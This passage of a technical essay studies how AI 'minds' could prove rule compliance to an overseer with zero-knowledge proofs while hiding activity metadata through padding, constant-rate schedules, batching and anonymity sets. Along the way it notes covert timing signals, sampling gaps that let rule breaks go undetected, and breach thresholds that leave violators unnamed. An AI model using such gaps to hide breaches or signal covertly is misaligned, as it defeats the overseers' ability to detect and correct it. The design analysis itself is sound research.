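where s is the number of seconds between ticks and ρ is the share of ticks that carry real episodes. The table gives the wait, which excludes proving time, and the work relative to unpadded proofs.

| Seconds between ticks | Proofs a day | Average wait | Work with average-length proofs | Work with full-length proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86,400 | 0.6 seconds | 8.6 | 48 |
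| 4 | 21,600 | 3.7 seconds | 2.2 | 12 |
| 6 | 14,400 | 9.8 seconds | 1.4 | 7.9 |
| 8 | 10,800 | 54 seconds | 1.08 | 5.9 |
| 8.5 | 10,165 | 4.4 minutes | 1.02 | 5.6 |

With a tick every 8 seconds, the mind sends only 8 per cent more proofs than it has episodes. A tick every 8.64 seconds would match the number of episodes exactly, but episodes sometimes bunch together and the prover could never catch up, so the queue would grow without limit.

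A mind that sleeps would have longer queues. If all 10,000 episodes fell within twelve waking hours, a clock that ticked every 8 seconds would leave 4,600 of them in the queue when those hours ended, and clearing it would take about ten more hours. The overseer would see an even stream throughout, but might learn of a breach ten hours late. That delay may be acceptable for an audit, but it would make the proofs useless to an overseer that wanted to check them before allowing an action.

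A queue can also leak information to other users of the same prover. *Quantifying the Information Leakage in Timing Side Channels in Deterministic Work-Conserving Schedulers* (2014) analysed common queueing rules under which a machine never idles while jobs are waiting. All of them leaked significant information about when other users submitted jobs, because one user's jobs delay another's. The paper suggests adding idle slots or partly randomising the order of jobs, but leaves the design of these measures open.

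An operator might want to speed up the clock if the queue grew too long, but the change would reveal to the overseer that the mind had been busy. If the change can happen at any second of the day, its timing alone can leak up to log₂ 86,400 ≈ 16.4 bits. If the operator can only choose between two speeds each midnight, the leak is at most one bit a day. A timetable fixed in advance reveals nothing, even if the clock runs faster in the daytime.

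### Predictive mitigation

*Predictive black-box mitigation of timing channels* (Askarov, Zhang and Myers, 2010) showed how a schedule can adapt while leaking only a limited amount of information. Their software, called a mitigator, holds each output until a predicted time. If the outputs are always ready by then, an observer learns only how many there were. If one is late, the mitigator switches to a new schedule, and the observer can see the change. The mitigator can meet any chosen limit on leakage if slower performance is acceptable.

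In a simple version, the predicted time doubles after each failure. Suppose it starts at 1 second and a proof takes 5 seconds. The mitigator raises the prediction to 2, 4 and then 8 seconds, and it releases that proof and each later one at 8 seconds until a proof needs longer. No proof in the invented regime takes more than 48 seconds, so the prediction would never pass 64 seconds and could double at most six times.

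Zhang, Askarov and Myers, in *Predictive Mitigation of Timing Channels for Interactive Systems*, extended the method to systems that answer requests. Suppose that M requests fall into R publicly known types and that no answer takes longer than T seconds. The leakage in bits is then at most

log₂(M + 1) × ((R − 1)(l + 1) + log₂(T + 1) + 1).

The first factor is the information in the timing of each schedule change, and the second limits how many times the schedule can change. The number l is how many late answers one type may have before they slow the other types too.

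In the invented regime, a year of proofs with one type of request can leak at most about 144 bits. Visible episode lengths could leak 34,600 bits in a single day.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method by placing a mitigator between a web browser and real websites. One page needed 49 requests. When they sorted these into seven types, the page took about 30 per cent longer to load, and at most 850 bits could leak over 100,000 requests. With only two types, the formula gives a limit of about 250 bits, but loading time nearly tripled because slow requests delayed fast ones.

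The method suits proofs that the overseer requests, because the formula assumes that the observer knows when each request arrived. It doesn't hide when a private thought ended. It would also adapt very little in the invented regime, where one episode in eleven takes 48 seconds to prove. The prediction would probably reach 64 seconds within a few dozen episodes and stay there, like a fixed deadline. A prover that handled one episode at a time on that schedule could release only 1,350 proofs a day, so the regime would need eight provers.

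### Who remains exposed

A low limit on total leakage can still leave a few secrets badly exposed. *Tail Victims in Termination Timing Channel Defenses beyond Cryptographic Kernels*, by Wei, Harris and colleagues, tested predictive mitigation on ordinary programs, including the Chrome browser loading 200 websites. The attacker studied 25 timings of each site, then used eight more to guess which site someone had visited. With the defence on, the right site was among the attacker's first three guesses only 10.7 per cent of the time on average. But for almost 9 per cent of the sites, the attacker succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time.

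Sites with loading times close to a doubling threshold were the most exposed, and the defence made some inputs easier to identify than they were without it. The exposed episodes could include a mind's crises.

Wei and colleagues also found that random delay gave uneven protection. A delay designed for a program that analyses graphs cut the attacker's success from 56.5 to 17 per cent, but the same delay left it at 41.5 per cent for the browser. In another test, they simulated a processor that accesses memory at a constant rate to hide which data a program is using. This raised the success of an attacker who used total running time to 95.4 per cent, from 67.8 per cent on an ordinary processor. The constant rate may have removed random variation that had made the running times harder to tell apart.

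Studies of web traffic raise similar doubts about low-overhead defences. According to Liu and colleagues, BuFLO, which sends data at a fixed rate, can in theory remove the traffic differences between websites, but it more than doubles the traffic. Mathews and colleagues re-examined nine defences that their designers had presented as efficient and found that most gave less protection than claimed. WTF-PAD, which disguises timing patterns, failed against a neural network that learned from the whole sequence of packets.

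One recent defence, WF-A2D, reportedly resisted seven known attacks 97 per cent of the time while adding less than 2 per cent to the traffic. That's impressive for so little overhead, but an overseer that keeps every timestamp can try future attacks on its old records. A constant-rate schedule avoids this problem because the records contain no differences for an attack to detect.

When full padding would slow a system too much, a designer can still look for the partial padding that leaks least. *Quantitative Mitigation of Timing Side Channels* (Tizpaz-Niari, Černý and Trivedi, 2019) does this within a set maximum slowdown. Choosing the best fixed padding for each secret is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case efficiently, but the paper gives an efficient algorithm that picks the best from a restricted set of choices. One of its measures, min-guess entropy, is based on a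 scheme's most exposed group of secrets, so it suits a mind that cares more about its worst days than its average ones. The same approach could help designers choose length tiers.

Wu and Ford (2015) built protection into a hypervisor, the software that lets several operating systems share a machine. The hypervisor gives the programs it runs an artificial clock and controls when their output leaves the machine. The prototype worked with Linux and programs written in any language, so a similar layer might protect a mind without changing the mind's code.

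### What FlashProve-Next permits

Song's system comes with an explicit list of what it may leak, which makes it a useful test of these ideas. The list includes everything a commercial language-model service already shows its customers, such as the request, the visible reply, its timing and the number of tokens, including hidden reasoning tokens. It also includes public facts about the system, such as the fixed size of a proof, the refusal rules and a log of outages.

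The list excludes the total number of requests, so each response has a random identifier instead of a serial number. A customer who received two serial numbers could subtract them to learn how many requests other customers made in between. Numbering a mind's episodes would reveal their count in the same way, while numbering the ticks would reveal nothing.

Letting a proof reveal the number of hidden reasoning tokens suits a company that wants to protect its model, but it would suit a mind badly, because that number is the length of a private thought. Song's design uses this permission by building each proof for the smallest power of two that fits the response. In a compliance regime, that choice would reveal the episode's length tier.

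The release rules would carry over better. The service reserves proving capacity when it accepts a request and releases the proof at a fixed deadline, even if the proof is ready early. Before the deadline, it returns only "pending" to anyone who asks for the proof. It returns "none" whether a request never existed, the customer cancelled it or its proof has expired.

Retries make a missed deadline unlikely. If each attempt has an independent 1-in-32 chance of failing, all four attempts fail about once in a million requests. Song treats this as an engineering assumption and hasn't established the real failure rate or the longest proving time. If the attempts ran one after another, the deadline would have to allow for four of the slowest proofs.

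### What one proof costs in 2026

Song's tests give some idea of how much work proving currently takes. They used Qwen3-0.6B, a very small language model with about 600 million parameters. The estimates for longer responses are counts of cells, the individual values the prover commits to.

| Quantity | Result | Status |
|---|---|---|
| First version, 152 tokens | 3,878 seconds, about 1,009 times as long as running the model | Measured |
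| Newer version, short response | 570 seconds, about 103 times as long as running the model | Measured, but the proof of zero knowledge is incomplete |
| Context of 4,096 tokens | 3.3 to 3.5 billion cells | Estimated |
| Context of 32,768 tokens | 5.2 to 6.6 billion cells | Estimated |
| Longest proving time and failure rate in service | None given | Open |

The newer version ran on a more powerful graphics processor and made 153 random checks instead of 315, so better algorithms account for only part of the improvement. It also used about 100 gigabytes of main memory. In tests on a larger model, Qwen3-4B, recording the trace reduced throughput by 1 to 13 per cent.

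If the estimates are right, padding a context of 4,096 tokens to 32,768 would increase the number of cells by a factor of only 1.5 to 2. Song estimates that a simpler design would have needed about eight times as many. Padding to hide length is much more practical when proving work grows this slowly. But the estimate for 4,096 tokens is lower than the 5.25 billion cells that the first version used for 152 tokens. The two figures may count different things, and a measurement at 4,096 tokens would resolve the discrepancy.

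Song reduces the work by checking only a random sample of the computation. With the default settings, a company could skip almost half of the computation and still pass. Sampling at this level may be enough to catch a company that secretly substitutes a cheaper model, but an AI can break a rule in a single step. Catching errors that affect a tenth of the computation takes about 6.6 times as many checks as the default. To catch one bad step in a million, Song's formula would require about 73 million random checks, so the prover might as well check every step.

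Song summarises results for several systems that check the whole computation. FlashProve, a separate system despite its name, took about 72 times as long to prove a model with 400 billion parameters as a production system takes to read the prompt. zkLLM took 803 seconds for a model with 13 billion parameters. For the older model GPT-2, ZKML took 3,652 seconds and zkGPT took 21.8. These results come from different machines and tasks, so they show only the rough scale of proving times.

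For a mind built like a language model, 100 times the mind's own computation therefore seems a reasonable estimate for proving compliance, if its rules are about as easy to check as the model's arithmetic. Splitting long episodes would raise this to about 150 times, and using the full 48-fold padding instead would raise it to 4,800 times. If the mind ran as an ordinary program inside a zkVM, proving would take hundreds of thousands of times its own computation or more, even without padding.

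Proving only some episodes would reduce the work. Song proposes committing to all responses and then proving a random 1 per cent of them, so that proving doesn't use more computation than the model itself. A compliance regime could commit at every tick and prove 1 per cent of the ticks. The choice of ticks would reveal nothing about the mind's activity, because it is random and includes idle ticks. Even with full-length padding, this would take about half the work of proving every real episode without padding. But a mind that broke a rule once would escape detection 99 per cent of the time, and one that broke it in 100 episodes would escape 37 per cent of the time.

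Trusted hardware, in which a chip certifies which program it is running, adds much less overhead. Song cites tests in which it slowed a language-model service by 2.9 per cent under heavy load and by 15.4 per cent when the service handled one request at a time. But the overseer has to trust the chip's manufacturer, and the mind has to trust that its secrets won't leak from the chip.

### Energy, storage and who pays

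At 570 seconds per proof, producing 10,000 proofs a day would keep 66 of Song's newer machines running continuously. Producing one proof a second would take 570 machines. If each machine drew 500 watts, electricity use would rise from about 790 to 6,840 kilowatt-hours a day.

The overseer has to check and store the cover proofs too. Song's newer version produces 8-mebibyte proofs that take about 11 seconds each to check, so one proof a second would take up 725 gigabytes of storage a day and keep about eleven processors busy. Using 223-kilobyte proofs from RISC Zero would reduce the storage to about 19 gigabytes a day.

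How well padding works depends partly on who supplies the computing for it. If the mind does, it gives up computing it could have used for thinking to hide when it is idle. Minds with less to spare might choose weaker padding, and the overseer could see which ones had. If the overseer supplies it, it has a reason to slow the clock or approve a scheme that uses less computing but leaks more. Charging every mind the same flat fee per tick, set in advance, would at least keep the charges from revealing activity.

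### What the overseer gives up

An overseer may have good reasons to want metadata. A sudden burst of proofs could mean that someone had taken control of a mind, a long silence that it had crashed, and an unusually long episode that it was stuck in a loop or in distress. A constant-rate schedule makes all of these look like normal operation.

Rules can replace some of these signals. Every proof could show that the mind's total computation for the day was below a limit, or that no episode lasted more than an hour. Each proof could also contain an encrypted message field of fixed size, which the mind would normally fill with random data but could use to ask the overseer for help. But the overseer would learn about distress only if the mind chose to report it, and someone who had taken control of the mind might prevent that.

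Such rules cover only the dangers that someone anticipated, whereas a record of activity can also reveal unexpected ones. A regime could keep part of that benefit by giving up some privacy, for example by publishing a noisy weekly total of the mind's computation. The total would show a large, lasting change but not a brief emergency.

The overseer also has its own reason to want a fixed schedule. If a mind could choose which 10,000 seconds of the day to send its proofs in, it could secretly signal up to about 44,700 bits a day to anyone watching the traffic.

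## What batching costs

Padding hides a mind's activity among dummy work, while batching hides it among other real activity by covering several episodes with one proof. A proof batched over time covers everything a single mind did in, say, an hour. The overseer knows which mind the proof covers, but not when in that hour anything happened. A proof can also be batched across many minds, so that the overseer can't attribute what it sees to any one of them.

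### Combining the proofs

A prover can merge finished proofs in pairs, as RISC Zero's "join" program does, until one remains. The invented regime completes about 417 episodes an hour. Merging an hour's proofs takes 416 joins in nine levels, and the joins within each level can run at the same time.

Plonky3's documentation gives timings for this kind of recursion on an Apple M4 Pro processor. A proof of 1,000 hashes took 728 milliseconds, and a second proof that the first was valid took 760. The next two layers took 174 milliseconds each, and later ones took 140. If a join takes one to two times as long as a later layer, combining 417 such proofs would take one machine six to eight minutes. The timings come from default settings, which leave zero knowledge off.

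Proofs from other systems are harder to combine. *ACE Runtime* (2026), a blockchain design, estimates that checking one Groth16 proof inside another on the common BN254 curve takes on the order of millions of constraints, compared with 34,630 for Penumbra's whole spending circuit. *Constraint-Level Design of zkEVMs* (2025) lists the overhead of each aggregation step as an open problem and suggests folding as a way to avoid checking a full proof at every step.

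Folding merges the claims before anyone proves them. Suppose one claim is that 2 × 3 = 6 and another is that 4 × 5 = 20, with all the numbers secret. The prover multiplies the second set by a random number, here 10, and adds it to the first, which gives 42, 53 and 206. These don't satisfy a × b = c, so folding uses the looser equation

a × b = u × c + e.

Each claim starts with u = 1 and e = 0. The folded u is 1 + 10 × 1 = 11, and the folded e, which holds the cross terms, is 10 × (2 × 5 + 4 × 3 − 6 − 20) = −40. The equation holds, since 42 × 53 = 2,226 = 11 × 206 − 40. If the second claim were 4 × 5 = 21, the right side would be 2,326 and the check would fail. The prover commits to the cross terms before it learns the random number, so a false claim almost never passes. One final proof then covers every claim in the batch.

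Batching can also save work by sharing a fixed overhead across transactions. In the *Execution Proof Performance Report* from the blockchain project Anoma, a proof for one transaction took 6.8 seconds and a proof for 16 took 18.5 seconds, or about 1.2 seconds per transaction. When the prover also had to run a signature check inside the zkVM, 16 transactions took 45.4 seconds.

### What an hourly proof shows

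A batch proof's size and checking time can reveal how much it covers. *Confidentiality-Preserving Verifiable Business Processes through Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2025) tested proofs for processes such as carbon accounting. Checking took 0.04 seconds for a proof of one activity and 0.73 seconds for a composite proof of 30, because the composite proof was larger.

Proof size can also grow more slowly than the number of claims. In *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents* (2026), one proof for 16 claims was 11.6 times smaller than 16 separate proofs and about 2.1 times faster to check. That saving fits a proof size that grows by 64 bytes whenever the number of proven bits doubles, so the size would still reveal the number of claims to the nearest power of two. Merging proofs in a tree with a fixed shape avoids this leak. In ReamLabs' *leanBench*, a benchmark of aggregated signatures,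 the final proof's size depended only on the shape of the tree. A mind with fewer episodes than the tree has places could fill the empty places with cover proofs.

As with single episodes, the mind needs to pad the computation itself only if the overseer can see the electricity use, the bill or a published size bound.

Even without padding, batching removes most of the leak. In the invented regime, an hour's total averages about 81 billion steps. An overseer who learned every total exactly would gain about 15 bits an hour, or roughly 350 bits a day, compared with 34,600 bits a day from the lengths of separate episodes.

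The totals vary little because long and short episodes average out. The standard deviation of one episode's length is about 319 million steps, or 1.63 times the mean. If the lengths are independent and the number of episodes is steady, the total of n episodes has a relative standard deviation of

1.63 / √n,

which is 8 per cent for 417 episodes. Replacing one of the shortest episodes with one of the longest moves the total by only a sixth of a standard deviation. About 24 such replacements in the same hour would move it by four, which the overseer would notice.

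The mind could also hide the total by padding every hour to four standard deviations above the mean, which adds 32 per cent to the work. An hour would exceed that limit less than once a year, and the prover could carry the excess episodes into the next hour to hide the overflow. The table applies the same rule to other intervals.

| Interval | Episodes | Standard deviation of total | Extra work | Average wait for the batch to close |
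|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 69 | 20% | 78% | 5 minutes |
| 1 hour | 417 | 8% | 32% | 30 minutes |
| 6 hours | 2,500 | 3.3% | 13% | 3 hours |
| 1 day | 10,000 | 1.6% | 6.5% | 12 hours |

Hourly batches add 32 per cent overhead, compared with 450 per cent for padding every episode to the maximum length. Splitting episodes into equal parts and sending one proof a second adds only about 50 per cent, with a much shorter delay than hourly batches. Hourly batches mainly benefit the overseer, who checks 24 proofs a day instead of 86,400. With RISC Zero's 223-kilobyte proofs, storage falls from 19 gigabytes a day to about 5 megabytes.

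### When busy hours cluster

The 32 per cent figure depends heavily on the episodes being independent. If the mind does everything in twelve waking hours, each of those hours has about 833 episodes and the other twelve have none. To make all the hours look alike, the mind must pad the quiet ones to the limit for a busy one, which raises the extra work to about 145 per cent.

Episodes in the same hour may also resemble each other, because a mind that is working on a hard problem has one long episode after another. If any two lengths in the hour have correlation r, the variance of the total grows by a factor of

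1 + (n − 1)r.

A correlation of only 0.01 raises the standard deviation from 8 to 18 per cent and the extra work to 73 per cent, and a correlation of 0.05 raises the extra work to about 150 per cent. Daily batches would restore much of the gain if the correlation lasted only an hour, but not if the mind spent whole days on the same problem. Nobody knows how large these correlations would be in a digital mind, so a designer would need to measure them before promising low overhead.

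### How long a breach goes unseen

With hourly batches, a breach at a random moment happens on average half an hour before its batch closes. If the prover starts work only when the batch closes, and is just fast enough to finish a padded batch before the next one closes, the overseer learns of the missing proof an average of 90 minutes after the breach. By then the mind has completed about 625 more episodes.

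The average time per query can hide this kind of delay. In the encrypted database built by Nie and colleagues, a batch of 5,461 queries took 7.53 seconds. That averages 1.38 milliseconds per query, but each client had to wait for the whole batch.

The prover could work on each episode as it finished and leave only the merging for the end of the hour. The overseer would then learn of the breach after half an hour plus the time for merging. But the hardware would be busy whenever the mind was, so anyone able to measure its activity could see the pattern the batch was supposed to hide. If the prover instead left all the work until the end of the hour, the operator would need many provers at once to get the proof quickly. *CrowdProve* (2025), a design for sharing proving work among volunteers, notes that batches create these bursts of demand.

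A regime could batch proofs only for rules that the overseer checks after the fact. If a mind is about to make a payment or send a message, the overseer will see the action anyway, so an immediate proof reveals little extra and lets the overseer block a forbidden action in time.

### Hiding among other minds

*SoK on Performance Bounds in Anonymous Communication* (Kuhn, Kitzing and Strufe, 2020) describes an anonymity set as the users who could have sent a message. If a batch covers 100 minds and the overseer has no reason to suspect one more than another, each has a 1 per cent chance of being the source of anything unusual. The number of users therefore affects security even for someone who uses the system perfectly, as *Anonymity Loves Company* (Dingledine and Mathewson, 2005) points out. A mind with an unusual rule or schedule may have few others to hide among.

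Members of one batch may have to prove the same thing. *ZK-AMS* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses folding to admit many people to an online platform at once, after each proves that they hold a credential issued to a unique human. This works only if everyone proves the same rule, so a mind with an extra restriction couldn't join the ordinary batch unless every member proved that restriction too.

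The list of members can also be visible. *ZK-AMS* publishes an identifier and a key for each person it admits, then uses a separate signature to hide which person owns which account. *OreProof* (Hrabar, Arshadi Soufiani and colleagues, 2026) combines many records about a gold shipment into one hash. The hash hides the records, but the system publishes the batch number, event type and company's identity alongside it.

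Changing groups expose their members to intersection attacks. A mind that keeps causing the same unusual event is in every affected batch, so the overseer can narrow the candidates to the members those batches share. A permanent group of 100 keeps the same anonymity set as long as nobody leaves. If one mind does leave and the overseer can see the group's hourly totals, it could use about five days of totals from before the move and five from after to estimate that mind's average activity to within about 10 per cent, even if every hour varied independently. Padding the group's total to a fixed size would prevent this.

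A larger anonymity set can also require more computation. Lin and colleagues hide who owns an account with signatures that took 19 milliseconds to create for a group of one and 3.4 seconds for a group of 256. They consider groups of 8 to 16 the most practical, partly because checking a signature on a blockchain is expensive. An overseer that checks signatures on its own computers could probably use larger groups.

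### Who combines them

Batching requires an aggregator to combine the proofs. If each mind finishes its own zero-knowledge proof first, the aggregator never sees a witness, but it sees when each mind sent its proof and whether the proof was valid. Batching then moves this metadata from the overseer to the aggregator. If the overseer controls the aggregator, batching offers no protection from the overseer unless the minds also send their proofs on a fixed schedule.

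Song requires that a batched proof not expose the other requests in the batch, but the proof's timing can still reveal something about the group. Chaliasos and colleagues note that when provers work in parallel and then combine their results, the delay depends on the slowest prover and the time needed to combine the results. A late group proof would suggest that one member had a long episode. Releasing every proof at a fixed time prevents this inference.

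Lin and colleagues try to protect secrets from the aggregator with homomorphic encryption, which allows arithmetic on encrypted numbers. The members fold their encrypted claims one after another, then jointly decrypt only the final result. The folding took 86 seconds for 16 members and 1,616 seconds for 128, and each doubling of the group multiplied the time by 2.5 to 2.8. The final proof took only about two minutes at each size. In a separate test without the encrypted folding, the final proof took 140 to 150 seconds for up to 1,100 members, and it was faster than their older, non-recursive method only for groups of about 800 or more.

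The protection weakens if the aggregator colludes with every member but one, because it can then subtract their contributions from the decrypted result and isolate the remaining member's. Lin and colleagues say this reveals less than that member's whole secret, but they don't claim confidentiality in that case.

Their argument also looks too weak when the secret values are small. In the folding example, the folded first number was 42 and the public multiplier was 10. Anyone who knew that both secrets were single digits could work out that they were 2 and 4 without colluding with anybody. Real multipliers are much larger, which makes two small values easier to separate. Many values in a witness are zeros and ones, so a compliance regime that revealed a folded witness would first need to fold in a random claim as a mask. Combining finished zero-knowledge proofs avoids the problem and is probably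 the better choice for minds.

### The anonymity trilemma

A relay could forward the proofs separately and hide who sent each one, instead of merging them. Debajyoti Das and others proved in 2018 that a network that does this can't combine strong anonymity, low delay and little extra traffic. *Comprehensive Anonymity Trilemma* (Das, Meiser and colleagues, 2020) extends the result to networks whose users coordinate their messages.

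In the model, time passes in rounds, and an observer watches every link and controls the recipient. The observer picks two users, one of them sends a message, and the observer tries to tell which. Its advantage δ is 0 if it can only guess and 1 if it is always right. Strong anonymity means δ is negligible.

If only one of the two users sent anything in the period when the message could have set out, the observer knows who sent it. Suppose N users take turns to send one real message per round, with B dummy messages for each real one and a maximum delay of ℓ rounds. With no dishonest relays, the original result gives

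δ ≥ 1 − min(1, ℓ(1 + B) / (N − 1)).

For 1,000 minds, one-second rounds, a ten-second delay and nine dummies per real message, δ is at least 0.9, so the observer picks the right mind of the two at least 95 per cent of the time. To bring the lower bound on δ to zero, ℓ(1 + B) must reach 999. A delay of about 17 minutes with no dummies would achieve this, as would 99 dummies per real message with the ten-second delay.

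If even one relay is dishonest, a constant delay gives strong anonymity only if every user sends a packet to help disguise every message. With 1,000 minds, that means 999 extra packets for each proof. *Techreport* (2026), a study of privacy for the computers that validate Ethereum's blocks, still summarises the trilemma as a choice of two properties out of three.

A designer can't avoid the limit just by accepting weaker privacy. Kuhn and colleagues found that the attack defeats even a system that lets the observer see how often each user sends and tries to hide only who sent which message. They expect the result to apply only to networks that pass messages through relays, and they consider several of the field's assumptions to have limited practical relevance.

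Compliance proofs fit some of the assumptions well. The overseer is a single recipient that wants to know who sent what, and it may be able to watch the whole network. But the model forbids merging packets, which is what aggregation does. An overseer that wants to know whether 100 minds complied doesn't need 100 separate messages. It can often wait an hour, and minds on a constant-rate schedule are already sending the extra traffic. The trilemma therefore doesn't rule out private batches. It is a more serious obstacle for a message that must arrive separately and quickly, such as an anonymous call for help.

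### Finding the member that failed

If a batch proof is valid, the overseer knows that every member complied, so there is no violator to identify. But if even one member can't produce a proof, nobody in the batch can be covered by an ordinary batch proof. If each episode has a 2^−20 chance of an honest failure, an hourly batch fails about once a day for 100 minds and about a third of the time for 1,000.

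In *ZK-AMS*, one member can stall the whole batch by withholding its part of the decryption. After a timeout, the system excludes that member and requeues the affected requests. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the system has no cryptographic way to hold the culprit accountable. In a compliance regime with a public list of members, the overseer would also learn from the exclusion whose proof was missing.

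To find a failure, an aggregator that holds separate proofs can check each one. Otherwise, the group can split in half, prove each half, and keep dividing the half that fails. For 128 minds, this finds a single failure in seven rounds. The 64 minds cleared in the first round stay hidden among one another, but the last mind cleared has a proof of its own.

Blockchains can open only the faulty part of a batch. In *A Secure Sequencer and Data Availability Committee for Rollups (Extended Version)* (2025), the system accepts a short signed tag for a batch unless someone shows that a particular transaction in it is invalid. *Lite-PoT* (2025) similarly skips an expensive check of jointly generated cryptographic parameters until a challenger points to the faulty element. Both need a challenger who can read the data. An overseer of private minds can't, so the aggregator or another member would have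 to report the fault.

*OreProof*'s combined hash lets the owner later verify one record without exposing the rest. If a mind's hourly batch failed because of one episode, the mind could prove the other 416 and let an independent panel inspect only that one. In a batch covering many minds, each could encrypt its identity so that such a panel's members would have to cooperate to decrypt the name of the one that failed.

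Opening a batch at the first failure would mostly expose innocent minds. In the earlier example, where honest failures were ten times as common as breaches, only about 9 per cent of missing proofs came from a breach. A batch could instead prove that at least 99 of its 100 members passed, without revealing which. Each mind's committed state could carry a hidden count of its missed proofs, and the panel could open the mind's identity after its second miss in a day. Honest minds would rarely miss twice in a day if their failures were independent. This threshold would also let every mind commit one breach a day without being named, which might be tolerable for minor rules but not for a rule against building weapons.

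An overseer might also deliberately cause a failure so that a batch gets opened. Kuhn and colleagues describe an attack in which the observer drops one suspect's messages and checks whether an expected message still arrives. An overseer that controlled a mind's connection could do the same, so the panel would need to determine whether the mind never made a missing proof or somebody blocked it.

If the overseer can't identify who broke a rule, it may penalise the whole batch. Minds would then have a reason to refuse to share a batch with any mind they considered risky. A mind with a poor record or an unusual way of thinking might have to submit its proofs alone, which would reveal the most about it.
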